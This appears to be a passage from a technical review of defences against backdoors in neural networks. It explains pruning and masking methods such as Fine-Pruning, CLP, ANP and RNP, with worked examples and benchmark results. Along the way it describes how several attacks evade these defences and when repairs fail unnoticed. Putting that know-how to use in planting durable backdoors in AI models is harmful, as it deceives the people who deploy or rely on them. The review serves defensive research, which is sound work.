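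The result for the pruning-aware speech backdoor is also hard to explain. If pruning removes only idle neurons, it should make little difference, yet attack success was 52% after fine-tuning alone and zero after Fine-Pruning. One possible reason is that the defender's stopping rule lets her prune useful neurons as well as idle ones. The network would then make more errors on clean data, which would give fine-tuning larger gradients. The study did not test this, but it would be consistent with the later finding that fine-tuning changes little in a network that already fits its data.

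The road-sign results are weaker than they may seem from the drop in attack success. Because that rate compares accuracy on triggered and clean signs, it can be converted back into recovery accuracy:

recovery accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the ordinary attack after Fine-Pruning, this gives 0.873 × (1 − 0.288) = 0.62. The repaired network recognised 62% of signs with a Post-it note, far more than the 7% after fine-tuning alone but still well below the 87% it recognised without a note.

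### The choice of defence as a game

The defender does not know which attack she faces, and the attacker may know which defences are common. Liu and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, both expressed as fractions. The results for speech recognition were as follows.

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
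|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

The entry for fine-tuning against the ordinary attack comes from a clean accuracy of 0.990 and an attack success rate of 0.435:

0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555

Fine-Pruning has the higher value in both columns, so the defender should choose it whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best reply is then the ordinary attack, which gives the defender a value of 0.968.

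Liu and colleagues also say that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. The speech results do not support this, since a defender who only fine-tunes does worse against the pruning-aware attack (0.468) than against the ordinary one (0.555). Their advice does fit road signs, where the same subtraction gives −0.064 for the ordinary attack and 0.453 for the pruning-aware one. For faces, the choice of defence hardly matters. Fine-tuning scores 0.978 against both attacks, and Fine-Pruning scores 0.978 against the ordinary attack and 0.977 against the pruning-aware one.

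The utility formula gives equal weight to a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success. An operator of a face-recognition lock would probably give up several points of accuracy to keep one intruder out, and a different weighting could change the utilities considerably. The game also includes only two attacks, so Fine-Pruning may not be the best choice against an attacker with other options.

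### The limits its authors named

Liu and colleagues did not claim that Fine-Pruning would stop every future attack. Fine-tuning starts from a point that the attacker chose, so it may settle on a nearby solution, if one exists, that fits the clean data and still contains the backdoor. They could not rule out that an attacker could arrange this. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly destroy the backdoor, but it would also destroy everything else the network had learned, so the defender would in effect be training from scratch. How much noise is enough remained an open question.

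They also tested the defence on only three networks, all convolutional with ReLUs, and could not say whether it would work on other types, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing.

### From first defence to standard baseline

The 2018 paper presented its methods as the first effective defences against backdoors in deep networks, but there were only a few attacks to defend against at the time. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that Fine-Pruning still removed BadNets in all 11 of their runs, but that fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and a related method together removed four other attacks in only 1 of 69 cases.

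Researchers nevertheless continue to compare new defences with Fine-Pruning. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists it among the three most popular baselines. It remains a competitive baseline for image classifiers, as none of the newer pruning methods that Dunnett and colleagues tested in 2024 improved on its median results.

Researchers have also applied the method to types of model that the original paper did not test. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline for networks that locate objects in pictures, including some built on transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to an adapter, a small trainable module within a model that processes both pictures and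 text. It largely follows the 2018 procedure, ranking the adapter's neurons by their average activation on clean data and pruning as many as possible, up to 95%, without reducing performance by more than 2.5%. It then fine-tunes for two epochs on 1,000 clean samples.

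## Scoring neurons by their statistics and weights

Fine-Pruning's ranking by average output misses backdoors in neurons that clean images also activate. Later methods score every neuron using other information, such as stored batch normalisation statistics or the weights. Several prune only the neurons whose scores are outliers within their layer.

### When a score counts as an outlier

The usual rule sets a threshold for each layer from the mean and standard deviation of its scores:

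threshold = mean + *u* · standard deviation

The defender chooses *u* and prunes every channel that scores more than *u* standard deviations above the layer's mean. Suppose nine channels in a layer score 1.0 and one scores 3.0. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. With *u* = 2.5, the threshold is 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7, so she prunes the outlier. With *u* = 3, the threshold is 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.0, so she keeps the outlier because its score does not exceed 3.0.

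A more extreme score would make no difference. If the tenth channel scored 100, the mean would rise to 10.9 and the standard deviation to 29.7, so the threshold for *u* = 3 would be exactly 100. In a layer of *n* channels, one score can be at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 3 for ten channels and 22.6 for 512, so the limit matters only in narrow layers.

Several outliers can also raise the mean and standard deviation enough to keep one another below the threshold. If two of the ten channels score 3.0, the mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8. Both channels are then only two standard deviations above the mean, so they are not pruned at *u* = 2.5. For any set of scores, at most 1/(1 + *u*²) of the channels in a layer can exceed the threshold, which is a tenth for *u* = 3. This bound limits the damage pruning can do to the network, but it also means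 the rule relies on backdoor neurons being rare. If a fifth of the channels shared the backdoor equally, the rule would miss all of them.

### Two-peaked responses to poisoned data

In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng and colleagues examined the values that channels produce before the ReLU. For each image, they recorded the largest value in each channel's grid. In an ordinary channel, these values form a single hump close to a bell curve, and adding the trigger hardly changes it. In a backdoor channel, the values from triggered images form a second hump some distance from the clean one.

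Their entropy-based pruning (EP) searches for this shape in the poisoned training set. The defender runs all the training images through the network, rescales each channel's values to mean 0 and variance 1, and computes the differential entropy:

*h* = −∫ *p*(*z*) ln *p*(*z*) d*z*

Here *p* is the density of the rescaled values. For a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, which is 1.42 when the variance is 1. A channel whose values form two humps has lower entropy. If 10% of the images contain the trigger and it shifts their values by five standard deviations, the entropy is about 1.1. Low scores are suspicious here, so the threshold is the mean minus *u* standard deviations.

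EP needs the poisoned training set, but the defender doesn't have to know which images in it are poisoned. It therefore suits someone who trained a network on a suspicious dataset rather than downloading a finished one.

Clean data could also produce two humps. Each class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so a channel that responds strongly to trucks and weakly to everything else might look much like a channel that detects a trigger in 10% of the images. Zheng and colleagues base their assumption of a single hump on a result for wide networks with random weights, and they acknowledge that it may not strictly hold after training.

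### Stored statistics that do not match clean data

For a defender who has only the network and some clean images, the same paper proposes batch-normalisation statistics-based pruning (BNP). The defender measures each channel's mean and spread on her clean images and compares them with the stored values, which also reflect the poisoned images. She scores the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two bell curves, it is

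*D* = ln(*s*/σ) + (σ² + (μ − *m*)²) / (2*s*²) − ½

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and *m* and *s* are the stored ones. If they match, *D* is zero.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and the trigger shifts its values by 5. If 10% of the training images are poisoned, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 1 + 0.1 · 0.9 · 25 = 3.25, so *D* is 0.28. If 1% are poisoned, *D* is 0.012. If 10% are poisoned but the trigger shifts this channel by only 1, because the backdoor is spread across many channels, *D* is 0.006.

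Training on poisoned data therefore produces some mismatch, but it may not be large enough to stand out. The mismatch also depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. If she edited the weights of an already trained network, the stored statistics were computed without any triggered images. Zheng and colleagues did not test such attacks.

They tested both methods in 2022 on ResNet-18 networks with 10% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, seven attacks had success rates of at least 93.9% before pruning. With *u* = 3, EP reduced the average success rate to 2.5%, and BNP, using 500 clean images, reduced it to 3.2%. Neither method lowered clean accuracy by more than one percentage point. For three of the attacks, including BadNets and Blended, BNP needed only ten clean images.

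On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, both methods reduced the success rates of six of seven attacks to 1.6% or less. The exception was Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection and which still succeeded 17% of the time after EP and 24% after BNP. On CIFAR-10, Refool also required more clean images than the other attacks, possibly because its two humps lie closer together.

Zheng and colleagues describe the two-hump assumption as an empirical observation and say that their methods work only if it holds. Dunnett and colleagues point out that Zheng's paper demonstrates the mismatch in stored statistics for only one filter and does not show how the scores are distributed across layers. The successful repairs are indirect evidence that the scores identified channels that were useful to prune in those networks. But the main results all use a poisoning rate of 10%, and in the example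 above the score was more than twenty times smaller at 1%.

### Filters that amplify small changes

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which Zheng and colleagues also introduced in 2022, needs no data. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. A channel with a high constant can respond strongly to a small change in the image.

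The exact constant is hard to compute, so CLP uses an upper bound. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The bound for a channel is therefore its largest singular value multiplied by those of the earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share the earlier factors, so the defender can compare these channels by their own largest singular values alone.

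The method reshapes each filter into a matrix with one row per input channel and one column per filter position, so a filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 64 input channels becomes a 64 by 9 matrix. It also multiplies the filter by its batch normalisation scale. It then computes the matrix's largest singular value and prunes the filters whose values are outliers in their layer. For a convolution, the reshaping gives only an approximation, but it takes much less computation than the exact calculation.

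The reasoning behind CLP is that a small trigger has to change the network's prediction on almost any image, so some channels must be very sensitive to it. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, the bound correlated strongly with trigger-activated change. However, a network can be sensitive without having an unusually sensitive channel, since a gain of 1.5 in each of ten layers multiplies to about 58. The score also measures the response to whatever input change affects the channel most, which may be unrelated to the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) criticises CLP for ignoring what could be learned about the backdoor from data.

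The original results were nevertheless strong. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and *u* = 3, CLP cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet with *u* = 5, the average success rate fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, with a one-point drop in clean accuracy. Pruning one network took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

The best *u* varied between architectures. It was about 9 for the VGG-16 network, a value that did not work on the other architectures. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general, but a defender without the trigger cannot tune *u* to her own network.

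CLP did much worse on PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies batch normalisation before each convolution instead of after it. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured an average attack success rate of 78% on CIFAR-10 after applying CLP. They suggest that CLP fails on this network because it computes the score only for a convolution combined with batch normalisation. If so, backdoor channels may still be sensitive in this network even though CLP's calculation fails to detect them.

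### Filters larger than their usefulness explains

Engineers who compress networks often delete the filters with the smallest weights. This works because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss. More useful filters therefore tend to have larger weights.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, argue that backdoor filters are larger than their contribution on clean images would explain, because they contain extra weights for the trigger. They measured each filter's size by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and its usefulness by how much the loss on clean images rose when they removed it. In ResNet-18 networks with six different backdoors, most backdoor filters had larger norms than clean filters of equal usefulness.

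Norm alone would be a poor score, because the largest filters include some of the most useful ones. Their method, MNP, gives each filter a mask value between 0 and 1 and searches for the values that minimise

clean loss + λ · Σ (norm × mask value)

where λ sets the price of keeping weights. Suppose removing either of two filters would raise the clean loss by 0.1, and their norms are 2 and 4. With λ = 0.03, keeping them costs 0.06 and 0.12. The smaller filter is worth keeping, but the larger one costs more than it contributes, so its mask value falls.

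This was enough against BadNets and WaNet, but not against attacks such as DFST and LIRA, whose backdoor filters can have small norms and look like redundant ones. Against these attacks, MNP first trains the network to misclassify clean images while shrinking its weights. The clean filters shrink faster, which exposes the backdoor filters. MNP also identifies the filters that matter most for clean accuracy and makes them less likely to be pruned. Li and colleagues report that MNP was competitive with ten other defences against ten attacks.

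The excess weight has a plausible cause, but it depends on weight decay, and DFST and LIRA show that a backdoor can exist without large filters. CLP may have the same weakness, because a filter's largest singular value cannot exceed its norm. A small backdoor filter would therefore also get a low CLP score unless batch normalisation scaled it up.

Some filters in the six networks contributed to both the backdoor and clean accuracy. Li and colleagues assume that the backdoor task and the clean task depend on different individual weights, so pruning a whole filter can remove weights that are useful for clean accuracy.

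### Weights that move when the network unlearns

Lin and colleagues score neurons by how much their weights change during unlearning, which is training in reverse. The defender adjusts the network to raise its loss on clean images until it classifies them no better than chance. The score, called neuron weight change (NWC), adds up the absolute changes in a neuron's weights:

NWC = Σ | weight after unlearning − weight before |

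Someone who knew the trigger could instead unlearn the backdoor by raising the loss on triggered images labelled with the target class. Lin and colleagues found that unlearning the backdoor and unlearning clean images tend to change the same neurons most, so the latter can help locate backdoor neurons when the trigger is unknown.

Their explanation comes from activations in the last convolutional layer. Triggered images activated some neurons in the backdoored network much more strongly than clean images. Unlearning the backdoor reduced these responses, while unlearning the clean task increased them further and drowned out the signals used to classify clean images. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) gives the related reason that neurons serving neither task hardly change, while strengthening the backdoor neurons is an easy way to spoil clean predictions.

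Both explanations fit the observations, but neither implies that only backdoor neurons will change. Lin and colleagues tested this by zeroing weights until the attack success rate was close to zero. For four attacks, clean accuracy fell to between 70% and 76% when they zeroed every weight of the highest-scoring neurons, but stayed between 81% and 83% when they zeroed only the most-changed weights within those neurons. The high-scoring neurons therefore also contained weights that the main task needed.

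The full defence zeroes 70% of the weights in the top 15% of neurons, then fine-tunes the network to repair this damage, with a penalty on large gradients to keep the backdoor from returning. In the 2024 tests on CIFAR-10, with PreAct-ResNet18 and 5% of the training data available as clean images, the average success rate of eight attacks fell from 97.3% to 2.2%, and average clean accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.7%. For BadNets, accuracy was 80.9% after zeroing and 90.7% after fine-tuning.

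*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a data-free version, in which the defender unlearns randomly labelled images of random noise instead. The resulting weight changes again correlated with those from unlearning the backdoor. This is harder to explain, because the noise contains neither the trigger nor any real object. The score may partly reflect how strongly a neuron influences the output, whatever task the neuron serves.

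The damage from pruning would fit that explanation. The defence, OTBR, has no clean images for fine-tuning, so it repairs the pruned network by averaging its weights with those of the original. It first aligns the two networks with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. This alignment moves some of the surviving neurons' weights into the pruned neurons' positions. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate on CIFAR-10, both in percent. LF is an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger.

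| Attack | Pruning only | Plain averaging | Averaging after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended | 69.1 / 4.7 | 92.1 / 16.8 | 92.0 / 1.6 |
| LF | 54.2 / 0.8 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 87.7 / 9.7 |
| SSBA | 40.6 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 40.6 | 85.3 / 9.5 |

Pruning disabled all four backdoors, but with SSBA the network lost more than half of its accuracy. Plain averaging restored the accuracy but also brought back much of the backdoor. Alignment gave a far better compromise between accuracy and backdoor removal, although the LF and SSBA attacks still succeeded on nearly one in ten triggered images.

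OTBR succeeded in all 16 tests across three datasets, and CLP succeeded in 2. Lin and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 10%, so a successful repair could still leave a usable backdoor. They did not measure recovery accuracy.

### Reconstructing the trigger first

A defender could measure each neuron's response to the trigger directly if she had a good substitute for it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), construct one by optimisation. For each class, they look for a small pattern that makes the network assign clean images to that class:

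altered pixel = (1 − *a*) · original pixel + *a* · pattern pixel

The opacity *a* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from pixel to pixel. The optimisation minimises the classification loss for the chosen class plus a penalty on the total opacity. The goal is a pattern that causes more than 99% of the images to be classified as the chosen class.

A backdoor provides a shortcut into the target class, so the pattern for that class need not be larger than the trigger. Other classes usually require a much larger change. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is unusually small compared with the median, which is less sensitive to a few outliers than the mean.

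The defender then runs clean images through the network with and without the reconstructed pattern, ranks the neurons by the difference in their outputs, and prunes those with the largest differences first until the pattern no longer triggers the backdoor. Unlike the other scores, this method tests the repair directly, but the test's reliability depends on how accurately the pattern was reconstructed.

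In a network that classified 43 kinds of German traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut the attack success rate from 97.4% to almost zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points. The top 1% of neurons could produce the backdoor on their own, but lower-ranked neurons could still produce it after those were removed.

The choice of layer also mattered. In a face-recognition network with only 160 neurons in the pruned layer, pruning reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. When Wang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer instead, attack success fell below 1% in all four of their BadNets networks, and accuracy dropped by less than 0.8 percentage points.

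The method failed on Trojan Square, a face-recognition network whose trigger strongly excites particular neurons. After the researchers pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3%. The reconstructed trigger was less than a tenth of the real one's size, appeared in a different place and activated the backdoor neurons only about half as strongly. A defender relying on the reconstructed trigger's success rate might have concluded that the network was nearly repaired.

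Reconstruction has several other known limits.

- **Large triggers.** In the traffic-sign network, Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the target class once the trigger exceeded 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture. For a sunglasses trigger, *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found that the reconstructions had the wrong size, shape and colour.
- **Several target classes.** With more than 8 of the 43 classes under attack, their small patterns no longer stood out as outliers, although the reconstructions themselves were still accurate.
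- **Several triggers for one class.** Each run tends to find only one of them, so the defender has to repeat the procedure.
- **Triggers that are not a fixed patch.** *UNICORN* (2023) notes that earlier methods assume a small, static pattern of pixels, and it proposes a more general description of triggers. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), triggers made of several parts also cause significant difficulty.

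A backdoor can go undetected even when its trigger always appears in the same place. In most of the configurations that *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) tested, Neural Cleanse flagged an average of only 19.6% of the networks with such backdoors.

A defender who has data containing the trigger can avoid this optimisation. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, studied a neural network that detects cyberattacks in network traffic records. They group the records by how much each input feature contributed to the prediction, then inspect the features that differ most between groups. After identifying the trigger features, they delete the weights that carry those features into the first hidden layer along paths typical of triggered records. In their experiments, the method worked when 1% of the records contained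 the trigger. Deleting individual connections is more selective than pruning whole neurons, but it can still remove weights that legitimate records use.

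## Learning which neurons to remove or restrain

Most of the scores described so far come from fixed formulas applied to each neuron separately. A defender can instead train a mask, as MNP does, by adjusting all its values together until the masked network meets some objective.

The hard part is choosing the objective. The defender can use clean images to check whether a mask preserves accuracy, but the network is already accurate on them without a mask, so accuracy alone is no reason to remove any neurons. She also needs a substitute for the trigger, one that activates the backdoor on clean images. The methods below differ mainly in what they use as the substitute.

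### Waking the backdoor by disturbing neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturb the neurons themselves. Their method, ANP, multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to 1:

perturbed output = max(0, (1 + δ) · (*w* · *x*) + (1 + ξ) · *b*)

Both δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.4, a neuron's weights and its bias can each grow or shrink by up to 40%. An optimiser chooses δ and ξ for all neurons together to maximise the loss on clean images.

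Wu and Wang did this to three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At every budget, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger. The clean network did not favour that class.

Network 1 of the toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the weighted inputs of *h*3 add up to 1 on a clean image and its bias is −1.1. The sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. A budget of 0.4 allows the optimiser to multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6:

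1.4 · 1 − 0.6 · 1.1 = 0.74

The output layer multiplies *h*3 by 3, so logit B for a clean class-A image rises from 0.5 to 2.72. This exceeds logit A, which is 2.5, so the network classifies the image as B even without the trigger.

Wu and Wang explain their observation in the same way, assuming that the backdoor neuron is dormant on clean images. This does not explain why the perturbation should single out a backdoor neuron that is already active on clean images.

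### Training a mask that withstands the disturbance

ANP then looks for a mask *m* that keeps the network accurate both with and without the perturbation. It minimises over *m*

α · *L*(*m* · *w*, *b*) + (1 − α) · max *L*((*m* + δ) · *w*, (1 + ξ) · *b*)

where *L* is the loss on clean images and the maximum runs over all δ and ξ within the budget. The first term protects clean accuracy and the second penalises neurons that the perturbation can exploit. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, which gives the second term four times the weight of the first.

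A mask value of 0 removes a neuron's weights but not its bias, which ANP keeps to avoid extra harm to clean accuracy. In the toy example, a value of 0 is enough to keep *h*3 silent. The perturbation can raise the factor on the weights from 0 to 0.4, but the sum is then 0.4 − 0.66 = −0.26, which is still negative.

Choosing between 0 and 1 for each of thousands of neurons is too hard to do directly, so ANP allows values in between during training and rounds them afterwards. The procedure has six steps.

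1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and a random perturbation for every neuron.
3. Move each perturbation by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the budget.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, change the mask values slightly to lower the objective, and clip them to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 2,000 rounds in the main tests.
6. Prune every neuron with a mask value below 0.2 and return the others to full strength.

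In networks with batch normalisation, ANP applies the perturbations and the mask to the learned scale and shift, because normalisation would cancel a perturbation of the weights and bias. If a channel's weights and bias were multiplied by 1.4, all the channel's values would grow by 40%, but so would their mean and standard deviation in the batch, and the normalised values would stay the same.

Wu and Wang say a small clean set is enough to learn the mask because the mask has few values. They count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, compared with 11 million weights.

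### ANP against six attacks

The main test used ResNet-18 and 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. Two of the six attacks were versions of the input-aware attack, one with a single target class and one whose target depends on the image's true class. Two others, CLB and SIG, leave the labels of the poisoned images unchanged. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both as percentages averaged over five runs. It includes results for fine-tuning at two learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

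| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7 / 100.0 | 90.5 / 11.7 | 87.2 / 3.0 | 92.2 / 5.3 | 90.2 / 0.5 |
| Blended | 94.8 / 100.0 | 92.1 / 47.2 | 89.0 / 10.2 | 92.4 / 65.4 | 93.4 / 0.5 |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.9 / 98.5 | 88.7 / 1.0 | 84.9 / 1.7 | 91.6 / 20.7 | 92.6 / 0.9 |
| Input-aware, all targets | 94.1 / 92.9 | 89.1 / 1.4 | 83.8 / 1.8 | 92.3 / 32.4 | 92.8 / 0.9 |
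| CLB | 93.8 / 99.9 | 91.3 / 12.5 | 88.3 / 1.2 | 91.9 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 4.0 |
| SIG | 93.6 / 94.3 | 91.2 / 0.4 | 88.6 / 0.4 | 91.6 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 0.3 |
| Average change, in points | | −3.53 / −85.24 | −7.04 / −94.55 | −2.00 / −76.33 | −1.47 / −96.44 |

On average, ANP reduced attack success the most and lost the least accuracy. Fine-tuning at the higher rate reduced attack success nearly as much but lost almost five times as much accuracy. On BadNets, however, ANP lost 3.5 points of accuracy, while Fine-Pruning lost only 1.6. Wu and Wang did not measure recovery accuracy.

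The perturbation was essential. When Wu and Wang trained a mask on clean loss alone, by setting α to 1, no mask value came near zero and the attack success rate stayed high throughout. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons, starting with those with the lowest mask values, disabled the backdoor but significantly reduced clean accuracy.

### Settings that clean accuracy cannot check

ANP worked against BadNets for any α between 0.1 and 0.6 and any budget between 0.2 and 0.7, so Wu and Wang conclude that its settings are easy to choose. They suggest that a defender plant a backdoor herself, tune α on it, and then use the same value on the suspect network.

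Their results for the Blended attack are less reassuring. They varied how many steps the optimiser takes in each round to find the worst perturbation.

| Budget ε | Steps | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy, % | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 93.62 | 65.19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 92.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 93.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 94.28 | 31.34 |

A stronger perturbation helped at the small budget but hurt at the large one. Wu and Wang reason that a very strong perturbation makes too many neurons sensitive, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. A defender could not have noticed the failure, because the network that still had a working backdoor had lost the most neurons and had the highest clean accuracy of the four.

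The right amount of pruning also depends on the architecture. Removing the backdoor from ResNet-18 required pruning at least 5% of its neurons, whereas pruning more than 5% of the neurons in MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, greatly reduced its accuracy. A cut-off on the mask values transferred better between architectures than a fixed percentage, and any cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on all four architectures tested. However, MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller budget, because training did not converge with a budget of 0.4.

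The results also depend on which layer is pruned. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer reduced attack success to 0.43% and left accuracy at 99.04%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer reduced attack success only to 4.42% and lowered accuracy to 92.48%.

### Disturbing the input instead

In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) repeated ANP's neuron perturbation on a BadNets network with only ten clean images. They found that the errors no longer concentrated on the target class, so the perturbation no longer revealed the backdoor. ANP also struggled on a small VGG network, where no cut-off gave both high accuracy and low attack success. They attribute this to the coarseness of pruning, since removing a channel discards everything it carries and a small network has fewer channels to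 spare.

Their method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), perturbs the input images and masks individual weights. It minimises over the mask *m*

α · *L*(*x*; *m* · θ) + β · max *L*(*x* + Δ; *m* · θ) + γ · Σ |*m*|

where θ stands for all the network's weights. The maximum runs over a single pattern Δ that the method adds to every image, and the absolute values of Δ may add up to at most τ. The pattern acts as a guess at the trigger. The defender does not know the target class, so Δ only has to cause errors of any kind. The last term pushes mask values towards zero. They stay between 0 and 1 after training, so AWM weakens many weights without deleting them and needs no cut-off.

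Training alternates between strengthening Δ and adjusting the mask. (The signs of both updates in the paper's printed algorithm are the reverse of what this objective requires, so anyone implementing the method should follow the objective.)

Chai and Chen tested AWM and ANP with only one clean image per class, ten in total, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Averaged over five attacks, AWM reduced attack success from 99.5% to 9.8%, while ANP reduced it to 36.2%. Their measure includes triggered images that already belong to the target class, so a network without a backdoor would score about 10%. But both methods also lowered average clean accuracy, from 88.2% to 75.1% with AWM and to 61.9% with ANP.

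The new substitute for the trigger caused only part of this improvement. In a BadNets experiment with ten images, replacing ANP's neuron mask with a weight mask, while still perturbing the network's parameters, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 73.3% and cut attack success from 34.4% to 10.2%. Perturbing the input instead raised accuracy to 80.4% and left attack success about the same. Adding the penalty on the mask then lowered accuracy to 76.5%.

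The limit τ on the size of the estimated trigger Δ also has to be about right. If τ is too small, Δ cannot capture the real trigger, and if it is too large, Δ moves away from the real trigger and the mask has to adapt to images unlike any the network will see. Chai and Chen recommend values between 50 and 1,000 for images of 32 by 32 pixels. AWM did not always succeed even with more data. With 50 images on the small VGG network, one attack with an almost invisible trigger still succeeded 45.4% of the time.

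### Unlearning the clean task, then recovering it

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) does not require estimating the trigger. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first damage the network's ability to classify clean images, then identify which filters interfere with restoring it.

The first stage is the unlearning on clean images that Lin and colleagues later used to score neurons:

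max over θ of *L*(*x*; θ)

The second stage freezes the damaged weights, written θ̂, and trains a mask with one value between 0 and 1 per filter:

min over *m* of *L*(*x*; *m* · θ̂)

The defender then applies this mask to the original network and prunes the filters with the lowest mask values. She raises the cut-off until clean accuracy drops unacceptably.

The unlearning and recovery stages are designed to work at different levels of detail. If recovery could change every weight, it could reverse the unlearning without revealing which filters do the most harm. Recovery instead uses a mask that can only weaken whole filters, so it has to improve clean accuracy by suppressing the most harmful ones.

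Li and colleagues say that recovery reuses backdoor neurons to compensate for lost clean features, which lowers the mask values of these neurons. A simpler explanation also fits their observations. They found that the damaged network tends to assign all clean images to the target class. Filters that push images towards this class therefore raise the clean loss, and the mask can lower it by weakening them. If this explanation is right, RNP is related to ANP, because both raise the clean loss until the backdoor becomes apparent, but RNP can change every weight by any amount.

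In experiments, recovery without unlearning did not lower attack success, and unlearning without recovery ruined accuracy on clean inputs. Each stage can train either individual weights or whole filters. Of the four possible combinations, only weight-level unlearning followed by filter-level recovery removed the backdoor features effectively.

With ResNet-18 and 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, RNP reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, while average clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. ANP left attack success at 14.3% and accuracy at 90.6%. RNP also pruned fewer neurons than ANP for all 12 attacks. For BadNets, RNP pruned 41 and ANP pruned 94.

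Much of the difference comes from one attack, FC, which makes the backdoor's features collide with those of clean images. Its success rate was 74.8% after ANP and 1.8% after RNP. Without FC, the average success rates are 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP. Li and colleagues suspect that ANP's perturbation cannot locate backdoor neurons that are closely entangled with clean features. This would fit Wu and Wang's explanation of their method, which relies on dormant neurons.

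RNP can unexpectedly do worse with more clean data. When Li and colleagues enlarged the clean set to 5,000 images, accuracy after the repair fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for some attacks. They suggest that more thorough unlearning led RNP to prune clean neurons by accident. They also report that RNP has trouble when at most 1% of the training data is poisoned, and that it loses too much accuracy on small architectures such as EfficientNet unless fine-tuning follows.

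### A mask whose inverse keeps the backdoor

All these masks are tested only on whether the network behaves well after pruning. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* also tests the inverse of the mask. Its method, IMS, trains a mask meant to remove the backdoor, together with an inverse mask meant to remove the clean task and keep the backdoor. If the inverse mask also removes the backdoor, the original mask has not separated the two tasks correctly.

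To exempt the neurons that both tasks share, IMS learns two numbers for each channel. The number *a* determines which of the two masks would prune the channel, and *s* determines whether the channel is exempt:

mask = σ(*k*(*a* − 0.5)) + *s* · σ(*k*(0.5 − *a*))

inverse = σ(*k*(0.5 − *a*)) + *s* · σ(*k*(*a* − 0.5))

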